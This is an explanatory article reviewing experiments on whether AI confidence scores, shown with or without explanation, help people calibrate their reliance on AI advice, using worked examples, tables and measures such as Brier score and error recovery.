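# How AI Confidence Scores Shown Without Explanation Affect Trust Calibration

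## What do a confidence score and trust calibration mean?

An AI confidence score is a number that an AI system shows beside an answer to estimate how likely that answer is to be right. Designers of decision tools add these scores so that people will follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Trust calibration is how closely people's reliance on an AI matches its reliability in each case. Often the interface shows only the number, without explaining what the percentage refers to, where it came from or how accurate earlier scores were. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether a bare number helps. In some, people did worse with it than with no number at all, while in others they did better with it than with an explanation of the AI's answer.

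Take an invented screen. An insurance clerk has to decide whether a claim is genuine, and the software shows "Genuine" with "87%" next to it. What can the clerk infer? If the software's scores have a good track record, about 87 of every 100 answers with this score turn out right and about 13 turn out wrong. The number does not show which group this claim belongs to, or whether the track record exists. Whether 87% is high enough also depends on the clerk. Someone who judges such claims correctly 95% of the time has, other things being equal, good reason to stand by their own verdict when it differs from the software's. Someone who manages 60% does not. (People also differ in what they take the percentage to mean.)

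### Where the number comes from

The simplest source of a confidence score is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into fixed categories such as "genuine" and "fraudulent". It computes a probability for each category, and the score is the highest of these. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used this type of score in an experiment where people guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. With only two categories, the highest probability is at least 50%, so scores range from 50% to 100%, and a score of 55% is barely better than a coin toss.

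A language model has no fixed list of categories, and developers have to get a score some other way. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort the methods into three groups. One uses the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. The model builds its text from small pieces called tokens and assigns each a probability given everything before it; multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer:

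$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *T* its length in tokens. Each extra token multiplies the probability by another factor below one, so long answers get tiny values. Developers often correct for length by taking the *T*-th root, but the result still reflects the probability of one particular wording. If a model could state the same correct fact in five ways, the probability is split among them.

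Another method is to prompt the model to give a percentage along with its answer. The model generates this percentage, such as "87%", in the same way as any other text. Researchers call this stated or verbalized confidence. The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often it gives the same answer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) scores an answer by the share of repeated samples, for example 20, that match it. A wrong answer would score 100% on this measure if the model gave it every time.

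The methods can give different scores for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that one model can have trustworthy token probabilities and untrustworthy stated confidence, or the reverse. The clerk's 87% might come from any of these methods, and the screen would look the same. A display can also show uncertainty instead of confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues used a bar whose red part showed uncertainty, so an answer with 87% confidence would have 13% of its bar in red.

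### Model calibration

Model calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match the share of its answers that are right. It is a property of many answers taken together, not of any single answer. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the answers with a score of 70% are right. Suppose a model gives ten answers a score of 70% each. If seven are right, the scores match the outcomes exactly. If only five are right, the model was overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if nine are right, it was underconfident by 20. Ten answers are too few to judge calibration, however, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly seven right only about a quarter of the time.

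Perfectly calibrated scores can also be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that giving every answer the tool's overall accuracy as its score brings the calibration error to zero. Right and wrong answers then get the same score, as with the ten claims at 70%. Suppose a second tool also gets seven of the ten right, but scores five claims at 100%, all of them right, and the other five at 40%, two of them right. Its scores are just as well calibrated, and the clerk now knows which five claims to check. This ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination.

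Two common measures treat the tools differently. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Both tools get zero. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

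where *p* is the score as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The first tool gets 0.21 and the second 0.12, because the Brier score also rewards discrimination.

Recent language models vary a great deal on this measure. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions, asking for an answer and a probability each time. Guessing at random and always reporting 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Random guessing is wrong three times in four, but it scores better than these five models because the reported 25% doesn't overstate the chance of being right.

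Confidence scores can be much further from actual outcomes on harder questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%. The gap is larger than it would be on an ordinary mix of problems, because selecting problems with high estimates also selects for overestimates. The model still tended to give higher estimates to the problems it went on to settle.

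Users can rarely look up how well a model's confidence scores are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Users who take an inflated score at face value will follow too many wrong answers, and they have no published figures to check the score against.

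### Trust calibration

The idea of calibrating people's trust predates today's AI and comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), gave it the form that most later work uses. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always match trust because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what people do. For example, an operator may trust a system fully but have no time to switch it on.

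Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do, an idea they credit to earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray. Overtrust, which exceeds the system's capabilities, can lead to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of them, can lead to disuse. The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

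They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in the automation's capability. A clerk who knows that the software is right 80% of the time, and trusts every answer to that degree, has good calibration on average but no resolution. The tool that gives 70% to every claim has the same limitation. A score for each answer can only help by improving resolution, which is why Zhang and colleagues speak of calibrating trust "on a case-by-case basis".

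For single cases, the usual terms are over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe actions, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats over-reliance as an action, distinct from any feeling about the system.

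The first item in Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Appropriate and greater trust are easy to confuse because more trust can raise accuracy without improving calibration. Zhang and colleagues found an example in an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to detect deception. The AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time. Accuracy figures and explanations made participants accept more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. Their results improved because the AI was much more accurate than they were, not because they had become better at spotting its errors.

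### Three displays and two kinds of explanation

Experiments on confidence scores mostly compare three kinds of display. An opaque display shows only the AI's answer, such as "Genuine". A score-only display adds a confidence score, as in "Genuine, 87%", but explains neither the answer nor the score. An explained display gives the answer and some account of why the AI gave it, with or without a score. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included groups for all three, with heatmaps or written rationales as the explanations. Its probability group saw a percentage for every answer option rather than a single score.

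"Explanation" here can mean an explanation of the answer or an explanation of the score. An explanation of the answer gives reasons for the verdict, such as highlighted words, the contribution of each feature or a written rationale. For the insurance claim, the reasons might be that the repair bill fits local prices and the photographs match the date of the accident. An explanation of the score covers what the number refers to, how reliable it has been, or why it is high or low in this case. The clerk might read that auditors confirmed 870 of the last 1,000 answers with scores near 87%, but that the software does worse on water damage. The clerk would need both kinds of explanation to know why the software reached its verdict and how often it has been right.

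Studies often blur the distinction between scores shown with and without explanation, so labels such as "confidence only" need checking against what participants saw. Zhang and colleagues worded their score as the model being "correct *N* times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one", which already explains what the number refers to. Their participants also had 20 practice rounds with feedback, which was enough to give them some sense of how reliable a high score was. Comparison groups can contain explanation too. Villavicencio and colleagues compared their scores with a baseline that had none, but the language model's answers contained reasoning in every group, so the baseline was not strictly opaque.

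### Measuring reliance

In many experiments, participants judge a case, see the AI's answer and then give a final answer. In others, they see the AI's answer from the start. The crudest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It includes cases in which the participant would have given the same answer anyway. A stricter measure is switching, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis observe that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, since both leave out whether the AI was right.

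Cohen and colleagues use a pair of measures that does take this into account. Agreement with correct advice is the share of the AI's right answers that the user adopts. Error recovery is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user rejects in favour of the right one. In a yes/no task, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, so error recovery and over-reliance add up to 100%. With more options, they can add up to less, because a user can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

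When each question has one right answer, the two measures fix the user's final accuracy. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, then

final accuracy = *a* × agreement with correct advice + (1 − *a*) × error recovery.

In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, the AI was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw probabilities adopted 75.8% of its right answers and answered correctly on 37.5% of the puzzles it got wrong, which gives the paper's reported accuracy of 60.5%. The formula also shows why trusting every answer works well when the AI is very accurate, because nearly all of the participants' accuracy then comes from adopting its right answers.

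Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than measuring how they use its advice, but it measures something else. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had about 300 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong in four of 15 cases. Trust on a questionnaire correlated only weakly with agreement and with switching (*r* = 0.25 for both, or about 6% of the variation), while agreement and switching correlated with each other at 0.70. Cohen and colleagues similarly found that error recovery on law-school admission questions differed significantly between displays, but trust ratings did not. More basically, a single rating of the whole system can't show whether people relied on its right answers and rejected its wrong ones, which is what calibration depends on.

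The behavioural measures also have weaknesses. To measure switching, an experimenter has to ask people for an initial answer, which can change what they do next. Asking for one increased over-reliance in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, although earlier work had found the opposite. All of these measures also assume that an answer is either right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a long reply from a language model may be partly right and that a user may use only part of it. Experiments on confidence scores therefore tend to use yes/no and multiple-choice tasks, which differ from how people use chatbots.

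This invented example compares the measures. The insurance software judges whether each of 100 claims is genuine and gets 80 right. One group of clerks uses the opaque display and another uses the score-only display. The last column shows a third group that relies on the software more selectively.

| | Opaque display | Score-only display | More selective group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's right answers followed (of 80) | 72 | 66 | 72 |
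| AI's wrong answers followed (of 20) | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Overall agreement | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| Agreement with correct advice | 90% | 82.5% | 90% |
| Error recovery | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Claims judged correctly | 84 | 78 | 90 |

With the opaque display, the clerks follow 72 right answers and reject 12 wrong ones, for 84 correct judgments, four more than the software alone. With the score, they follow the AI less often, but all six extra rejections are of right answers. They catch no more errors than before and end up with 78 correct judgments, fewer than the software alone. Their trust, measured by how often they follow the AI, falls, and their calibration gets worse. The selective group also follows the AI in 74 cases, but it rejects six more wrong answers than the clerks with the opaque display and no more right ones, for 90 correct judgments. An experimenter who recorded only overall agreement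 with the AI could not tell these last two groups apart.

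## Does a score on its own help users more than no score?

In the insurance example, the clerks who saw a score rejected more of the software's right answers and caught no more of its wrong ones. *Transparency and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner, 2020) found nearly the same pattern with real people. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found nearly the opposite, that people who saw a score followed the AI more often when it was most likely to be right. Both experiments used classifiers rather than language models, and the score didn't make people's final answers more accurate in either one.

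### A score that made people reject right answers

In a study by Schmidt and colleagues, 200 participants each judged whether 50 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI that was right 80% of the time gave a verdict on every review. One group saw only the verdict, a second also saw a confidence score from 0 to 100, a third saw the verdict with words in the review highlighted to explain it, and a fourth saw the verdict with both the score and the highlights. Participants got no feedback on whether their judgments were right.

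The score cut the odds that a participant followed a correct verdict by about 40% (regression coefficient −0.513; *e*^−0.513 ≈ 0.60). It barely changed how often participants followed wrong ones. Trust calibration therefore got worse, because under-reliance grew while over-reliance stayed about the same.

When people already follow nearly all correct verdicts, a 40% cut in the odds of following them lowers the rate by only a few percentage points. Suppose someone follows 95 of every 100 correct verdicts, which is odds of 19 to 1. A 40% cut brings the odds to 11.4 to 1, or about 92 of every 100. They would then reject about eight correct verdicts per 100 instead of five.

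Over the experiment as a whole, participants treated the AI's verdicts as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant followed the AI | 93.8% | 37.4% |
| Participant rejected the AI | 6.2% | 62.6% |

If the AI is right on 80 of 100 reviews, these rates mean participants would reject about five of its correct verdicts and follow seven or eight of its wrong ones. Their final accuracy would be roughly 88%, well above the AI's 80%, so they understood the film reviews well and caught most of the AI's mistakes unaided. Over-reliance still caused more errors than under-reliance did, and showing the score increased under-reliance without reducing over-reliance.

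The highlights also did harm, and accuracy was lowest in the group that saw both highlights and the score, so the missing explanation can't be blamed for all of this. If the score's only problem had been a lack of reasons, adding them should have helped. Perhaps almost any extra information hurts performance when people already do a task well, though the experiment can't establish that either.

The payment rule is another complication. Participants earned a bonus only if their accuracy passed a threshold set above the AI's accuracy. Anyone who copied every verdict would finish at about 80% and miss the bonus, so participants had to overrule the AI somewhere, and a middling score was an obvious place to do it. The rule applied to all four groups, so it can't explain the difference between them by itself, but it may have made people more sensitive to any sign of doubt on the screen.

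### A score that people followed when it was high

Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each case in their income task described a person from the 1994 US census by eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. Few people have practice at guessing incomes, so to bring participants closer to the AI's level, the researchers showed beside each attribute how many people in ten with that attribute earned more than $50,000, such as five in ten for executives and managers.

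After the 20 practice rounds, participants completed 40 paid ones. In each round, they made their own guess, saw what their version of the display showed about the AI, and then chose between their guess and the AI's. They then learned whether each guess was right. They earned five cents for a right final answer and lost two cents for a wrong one.

The task had eight versions, with nine people in each. Half of the participants saw a score. Half saw the AI's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. For half, the AI used all eight attributes; for the rest, it left out marital status, and the researchers told them so. Half of the people who saw a score therefore saw it without the AI's prediction, which is not a score-only display in the sense used here. The effect of the score did not differ detectably between people who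 saw the prediction and those who did not, but the often-quoted results pool the two groups.

The researchers also chose cases in an unusual way, drawing eight from each ten-point band of scores between 50% and 100%, so participants saw far more low scores than in a random sample. This lowered the AI's accuracy to 75%, from about 84% on ordinary census cases. Well-calibrated scores should result in 75% accuracy with this mix, since that is the average of the five bands' midpoints.

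Without the score, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about equally often in every confidence band, because they could not tell its strong predictions from its weak ones. With the score, they switched much more often when it was above 80%. The effect of the score depended significantly on the band (*F*(4, 256) = 15.8, *p* < .001). Overall agreement with the AI followed the same pattern, but more weakly. This is the improvement in resolution, in Lee and See's sense, that a score for each case is supposed to bring.

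However, nearly all of the score's effect came from the top of the scale. Scores between 50% and 80% made little difference, and participants seemed to trust the AI slightly less than people who saw no score only when the score was below 60%. High scores encouraged people to follow the AI, but low scores hardly worked as a warning. This seriously limits the use of confidence scores to reduce over-reliance, because catching errors depends on people noticing the low scores.

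The wording of the score affects what this experiment can show about unexplained scores. Participants read "correct *N* times out of 10" for similar people, not a bare "87%". The researchers chose a frequency because earlier work had suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Together with the practice rounds and running feedback, this wording made the display closer to a score with a short explanation than to the unexplained percentage on the insurance clerk's screen. Rounding may have strengthened the message further, since a score of 95% or more rounds to "10 times out of 10", which gives a reader little reason to disagree.

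### Why better-placed trust did not raise accuracy

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between participants who saw the AI's confidence score and those who didn't. Participants alone got 65% of the cases right, and the AI got 75%. The researchers had expected that people who knew when to trust the AI would get more cases right, perhaps more than the AI itself.

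Their explanation is that people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases. When the AI's confidence score was high, people mostly agreed with the AI already, so there were few disagreements that the score could help resolve. When the score was low, the case was usually hard for people too, and their own guesses were no better than the AI's.

A little algebra shows how tight this limit is. Call the AI's accuracy on some set of cases *a* and the user's *h*. Each consists of the cases that both get right plus the cases that only one of them gets right. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared part:

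$$a - h = P(\text{only AI right}) - P(\text{only user right})$$

In a yes/no task, exactly one side is right whenever the user and the AI disagree. So wherever the AI is more accurate than the user, it is right in more than half of their disagreements, and a user who has only the score does best by always switching to the AI's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI was more accurate than their participants in every band of scores, though the gap was smaller in the lowest. Even a score of 55% was a reason to switch, because the participants' own guesses were less accurate. Copying the AI throughout would have produced 75% accuracy, and participants could not have beaten that using the score alone. They also needed a way to recognise the cases where they knew more than the AI.

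Invented figures make it easier to see how little there was to gain. Take 100 cases with high scores and 100 with low ones:

| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 35 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 25 |
| Only the user right | 4 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 20 |

Suppose that users without a score switch to the AI's answer in half of their disagreements, chosen roughly at random. With a score, they switch in 75% of high-confidence disagreements and 40% of low-confidence ones, a clear improvement in trust calibration. In the high-confidence disagreements, the AI is right 18 times and the users 4 times, so switching more often gains them a quarter of the difference, or 3.5 right answers. In the low-confidence disagreements, they lose half an answer by switching less often, because the AI is still right slightly more often than they are. The net gain is three right answers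 in 200 cases, or 1.5 percentage points, which an experiment with 36 people in each group would probably miss.

The real experiment found no accuracy gain, but this is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. Zhang and colleagues also did not test their explanation directly. They tried to give participants knowledge that the AI lacked by removing marital status from one version of it, but this lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. Participants gained almost no real advantage over this version, and they followed it as often as the full one.

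*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested a task with more room for improvement, in which people judged beer reviews with an AI about as accurate as they were. Alone, people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendations with confidence scores reached 89%. A team can beat both of its members only if they make some different mistakes and the person can sometimes tell whose answer to keep. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account. The result doesn't show how much the scores contributed, because the comparison is with people and AI working separately rather than with people who saw the recommendations alone.

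### Nine people with an explanation in place of the score

Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same procedure, but replaced the score with an explanation of the AI's answer. The explanation was a bar chart based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the attributes behind it. Orange bars showed attributes that pushed the prediction above $50,000, and blue bars showed those that pushed it below. In principle, a reader could work out the AI's confidence from the chart, because confidence is low when the orange and blue bars nearly cancel out.

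Participants who saw the explanation switched to the AI about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, as did those who saw neither the explanation nor the score. Overall switching did not differ significantly between these two groups (*p* = .66). Participants who saw the score switched more often than those who saw the explanation (*p* < .001) or neither (*p* = .011). Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the three displays, although it was lowest with the explanation.

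The researchers suspect that people judged the chart by whether its longest bar made sense. Marital status often had the longest bar, and because it is a sensible predictor of income, the chart looked reasonable whether or not the AI was sure of its prediction.

This experiment had nine participants, whom the researchers compared with two groups of nine from the earlier experiment. They had recruited those groups separately, so they did not randomly assign people to see the explanation or the score. Groups of nine can reveal a large effect, as they did for the score, but they can't rule out a moderate benefit from explanations. The experiment also tested only one style of chart. The lack of effect from explanations among these 27 people is therefore weak evidence for a general rule.

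### What could account for the opposite results?

The two 2020 experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference can take the credit:

| | Schmidt and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Positive or negative film review | Income above or below $50,000 |
| Form of the score | Number from 0 to 100 | "Correct *N* times out of 10" for similar people |
| Practice with feedback | None | 20 rounds |
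| Feedback during the task | None | After every case |
| Payment | Bonus above a threshold higher than the AI's accuracy | 5 cents for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 75% |

The findings conflict partly because the studies grouped decisions differently. Schmidt and colleagues grouped them by whether the AI was right, while Zhang and colleagues grouped them by the score. People can follow high scores more than low ones and still reject more right answers overall than they would without a score, if they discount the many right answers that come with middling scores. Zhang and colleagues' participants did not do this, since the score made them switch to the AI's answer more often on average.

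Feedback is the most plausible explanation among the real differences between the studies. Before the first paid case, Zhang and colleagues' participants had seen 20 predictions with their scores and found out whether each was right, so they could learn to take "9 times out of 10" seriously. Schmidt and colleagues' participants could test a score only against their own reading of the review. If a review seemed clearly positive and the AI gave a score of 70 for "positive", they could not tell from the screen whether a 70 was good or bad. Participants in a later income task with practice and feedback also did better with a score. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 82.5% with a score and 79.0% with the answer alone.

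The payment rules also encouraged opposite behavior. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, someone who always copied the AI would earn an average of 3.25 cents a case, compared with 2.55 cents for someone who relied on their own guesses and was right 65% of the time. Under Schmidt and colleagues' rule, always copying the AI earned no bonus. Zhang's participants may therefore have read a score as permission to follow the AI, while Schmidt's read it as a hint about where to overrule it.

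The participants' skill relative to the AI also differed. Readers of film reviews caught more than 60% of the AI's mistakes, while the people guessing incomes were worse than the AI at every confidence level. Relying more on the AI tends to help people who are worse than it and hurt people who are better.

None of the experiments in this section varied the feedback, the payment or the wording on its own, so these explanations remain guesses. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), however, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers did test whether the AI's accuracy makes a difference.

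### The same display with a worse and a better AI

Their 135 participants sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear", "bottle" and "truck". The researchers varied the visual noise in the pictures from none to enough to make them very hard to recognise. In each of 192 trials, participants chose a category, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer and then saw the correct one. Each person worked with one of three image classifiers: one clearly less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate.

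About half of the participants saw the AI's advice as a single category highlighted in green. The others saw its confidence in all 16 categories as shades of green, darker for higher confidence, with a colour bar as a key but no numbers. This display showed more than a confidence score does, since users could also see the AI's second and third choices.

Whether confidence helped depended on the classifier:

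| | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate AI | Down 23% | Up 56% |
| AI about equal to people | No significant change | Up 41% |
| Most accurate AI | Up 14% | Down 30% |

People who saw the worst classifier's confidence changed their answers more often and were less accurate than people who saw only its answer. Showing the best classifier's confidence led to fewer changes and higher accuracy. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the answer of a very good AI deferred to it too readily, even when they were sure of themselves, and that seeing low confidence scores gave the others a reason to keep their own answers.

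The researchers suspect that poor calibration caused the harm with the worst classifier, which had no extra training on noisy pictures and had the largest mismatch between confidence and accuracy of the three. But accuracy and calibration changed together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. The evidence is also weaker than the 192 trials per person suggest. Each combination of classifier and display had only 20 to 24 people. The regression, as described, accounts for the noise in the pictures but not for differences between participants, so its margins of error are probably too narrow. It also compares only final answers, so if one group happened to be better at the task from the start, its display would appear to have helped.

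The image study does not settle the dispute between the 2020 experiments. Showing confidence lowered accuracy when the AI was worse than its users, roughly as in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment. But it did so by making people switch answers more often, whereas Schmidt and colleagues' participants followed the AI less. Showing confidence raised accuracy when the AI was better than its users, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but it did so by making people switch less often. The image study does show that feedback doesn't guarantee that users will benefit from a confidence score. All participants saw the correct answer after every picture, yet the display still seems to have hurt those who had the worst classifier.

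### Pilots who could watch confidence change

The most favourable result is also the oldest, and it comes from the setting least like a web page showing a percentage. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, put 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Ice can make an aircraft stall, or lose lift, and the right response depends on where the ice is. A decision aid built on a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, helped the pilots detect icing and respond to it.

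Thirty pilots each flew 28 approaches. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other fifteen also saw continual updates of the aid's confidence in its own performance and the trend in that confidence over time. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

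That last result suggests that the pilots benefited from being able to change a wrong choice, which few experiments on confidence scores allow. Pilots who choose wrongly feel the aircraft respond and can still correct the mistake, so a drop in the score can come in time to help. Someone classifying a film review, by contrast, cannot change the answer after clicking "positive". The pilots were also professionals doing a familiar task, and avoiding a stall is a much stronger incentive than earning a few cents.

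McGuirl and Sarter compared case-by-case confidence with a figure for the aid's general reliability, rather than with no information. The general figure is like a tool that gives every claim a score of 70%, while case-by-case confidence is like one that separates the safe claims from the doubtful ones. The group that saw case-by-case confidence did better in practice.

### Do the results hold for language models?

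None of the later researchers discussed here exactly repeated either 2020 experiment. Several tested the same question on other tasks, and their results mostly fall between those of the 2020 experiments, with little or no effect on accuracy.

A study using animal pictures by Barbosa and colleagues (2022) gave early support to Schmidt and colleagues' result. Adding class probabilities to an AI's labels brought no significant improvement and in some cases made people more sceptical of the AI, according to the review of earlier work in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025).

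The study by Villavicencio and colleagues is closer to how people now use AI. Its 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of written answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Four of the model's answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group of 48 saw a single uncertainty score, self-reported by the model, for each whole answer, and another group of 48 saw no score. The other two groups saw more detailed displays of uncertainty.

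| | No score | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right answers | 82.7% | 76.6% |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| Final accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Still, the odds of following a right answer were about a third lower with the score, close to Schmidt and colleagues' 40%, and people were no better at rejecting wrong answers. The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a doubling of the odds, which is a larger effect than Schmidt and colleagues found. So the experiment doesn't confirm the earlier harm, but it doesn't give much reason to dismiss it either.

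The score may have affected how people checked the answers. Participants who saw it reported using a web search on 53% of the wrong answers and 38% of the right ones, a significant difference. Without the score, the figures were 57% and 48%, and the difference was not significant. The main change was that people with a score searched less when the model was right, which saves effort but doesn't catch errors.

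*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answer questions together with AI systems and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. This is hard to reconcile with the sharp rise in switching above 80% that Zhang and colleagues found, though *AI, Take the Wheel* looked at choices in a more natural setting and was not designed to compare displays with and without a score.

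The largest test, reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), had 1,161 people in its main analysis. Participants answered ten yes/no questions that required reasoning from facts, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They could then revise their answers and estimates. A control group received no new information before revising. A second group saw a language model's answer (from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, all from 2024), and a third saw both the answer and the model's stated probability of being correct. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates.

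| | Model's answer | Answer and score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 63.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy after | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Own confidence before | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| Own confidence after | 77.7% | 84.5% |

The model's answer improved people's accuracy. Adding the score brought no significant further gain, but it made people more confident. Those who saw the score ended up 84.5% sure of answers that were right 69.9% of the time, a gap of almost 15 percentage points, compared with about nine for people who saw the answer alone. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this overconfidence, which harms people who have to decide how much money or effort to stake on an answer.

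People and models were unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their confidence levels, so overlapping errors can't explain this missing gain. The scores were also informative. When the model's score was above 90%, its answer was right in more than three-quarters of cases. At 90% or lower, it was right only about half the time, and people's own first answers were better. The accuracy rates that Sun and colleagues report imply that someone who followed the model only when its score was above 90%, and otherwise kept their own answer, would have been right about 72% of the time. That is two points more than people who saw the score achieved, and a little over three more than copying the model every time.

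Participants didn't find this rule because the models rarely gave a score that looked low. Answers with a score of 85% were right only slightly more than half the time, but 85% looks like a reason to agree. When the model's score was 90% or lower, accuracy fell by roughly three points relative to the control group, whether or not people saw the score. Participants who saw these scores became more confident, even though the scores were a warning that the answer could easily be wrong.

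## How does a score on its own compare with an explanation?

A score of 85% gives people some idea of how sure an AI is, but it can't show them where the AI went wrong. An explanation of the answer might, if they can check it. Cohen and colleagues tested scores and explanations on logic questions and visual puzzles, with an AI that was right on 60% of the items in each task. On the logic questions, people did far better with an explanation than with a score. On the puzzles, they caught more of the AI's errors with a score, although that difference may be due to chance.

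### Logic questions

The logic questions came from the LSAT, the admission test for law schools in the United States. Each question gives a short argument and four options, and may, for example, ask which option weakens the argument most. Cohen and colleagues divided 80 university students into four groups of 20 and paid them for each right answer. Every student answered ten questions and saw the option ChatGPT-5 had chosen for each. One group saw nothing more, one also saw a probability for each option, one also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5, and one also saw an explanation written by human experts.

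| | Probabilities | Answer alone | Expert explanation | ChatGPT-5's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | 55.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Error recovery | 35.0% | 27.5% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Final accuracy | 47.0% | 48.5% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations scored above 60%, the score they would have got by copying all its answers. Their accuracy was significantly higher than that of every other group (*p* < .001). Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw probabilities and people who saw the answer alone, with a gap of three answers out of 200. The probability group adopted nine fewer right answers and corrected six more wrong ones, which looks more like general caution than a better sense of when ChatGPT-5 was wrong.

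Cohen and colleagues also report a significant difference in error recovery, but they print the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy (*H* = 22.30), so one is probably a copying mistake. A rough calculation suggests the mistake is in the recovery figure. Each person saw only four wrong answers, so individual recovery rates vary a lot by luck. If luck were the only source of variation within groups, the accuracy rates in the table would give a statistic of about 24, close to the printed one, and the recovery rates would give about 6, below the 7.8 needed for significance. The case for the explanation doesn't depend on the recovery result, because four-fifths of its 25.5-point lead over the probabilities came from people adopting more right answers.

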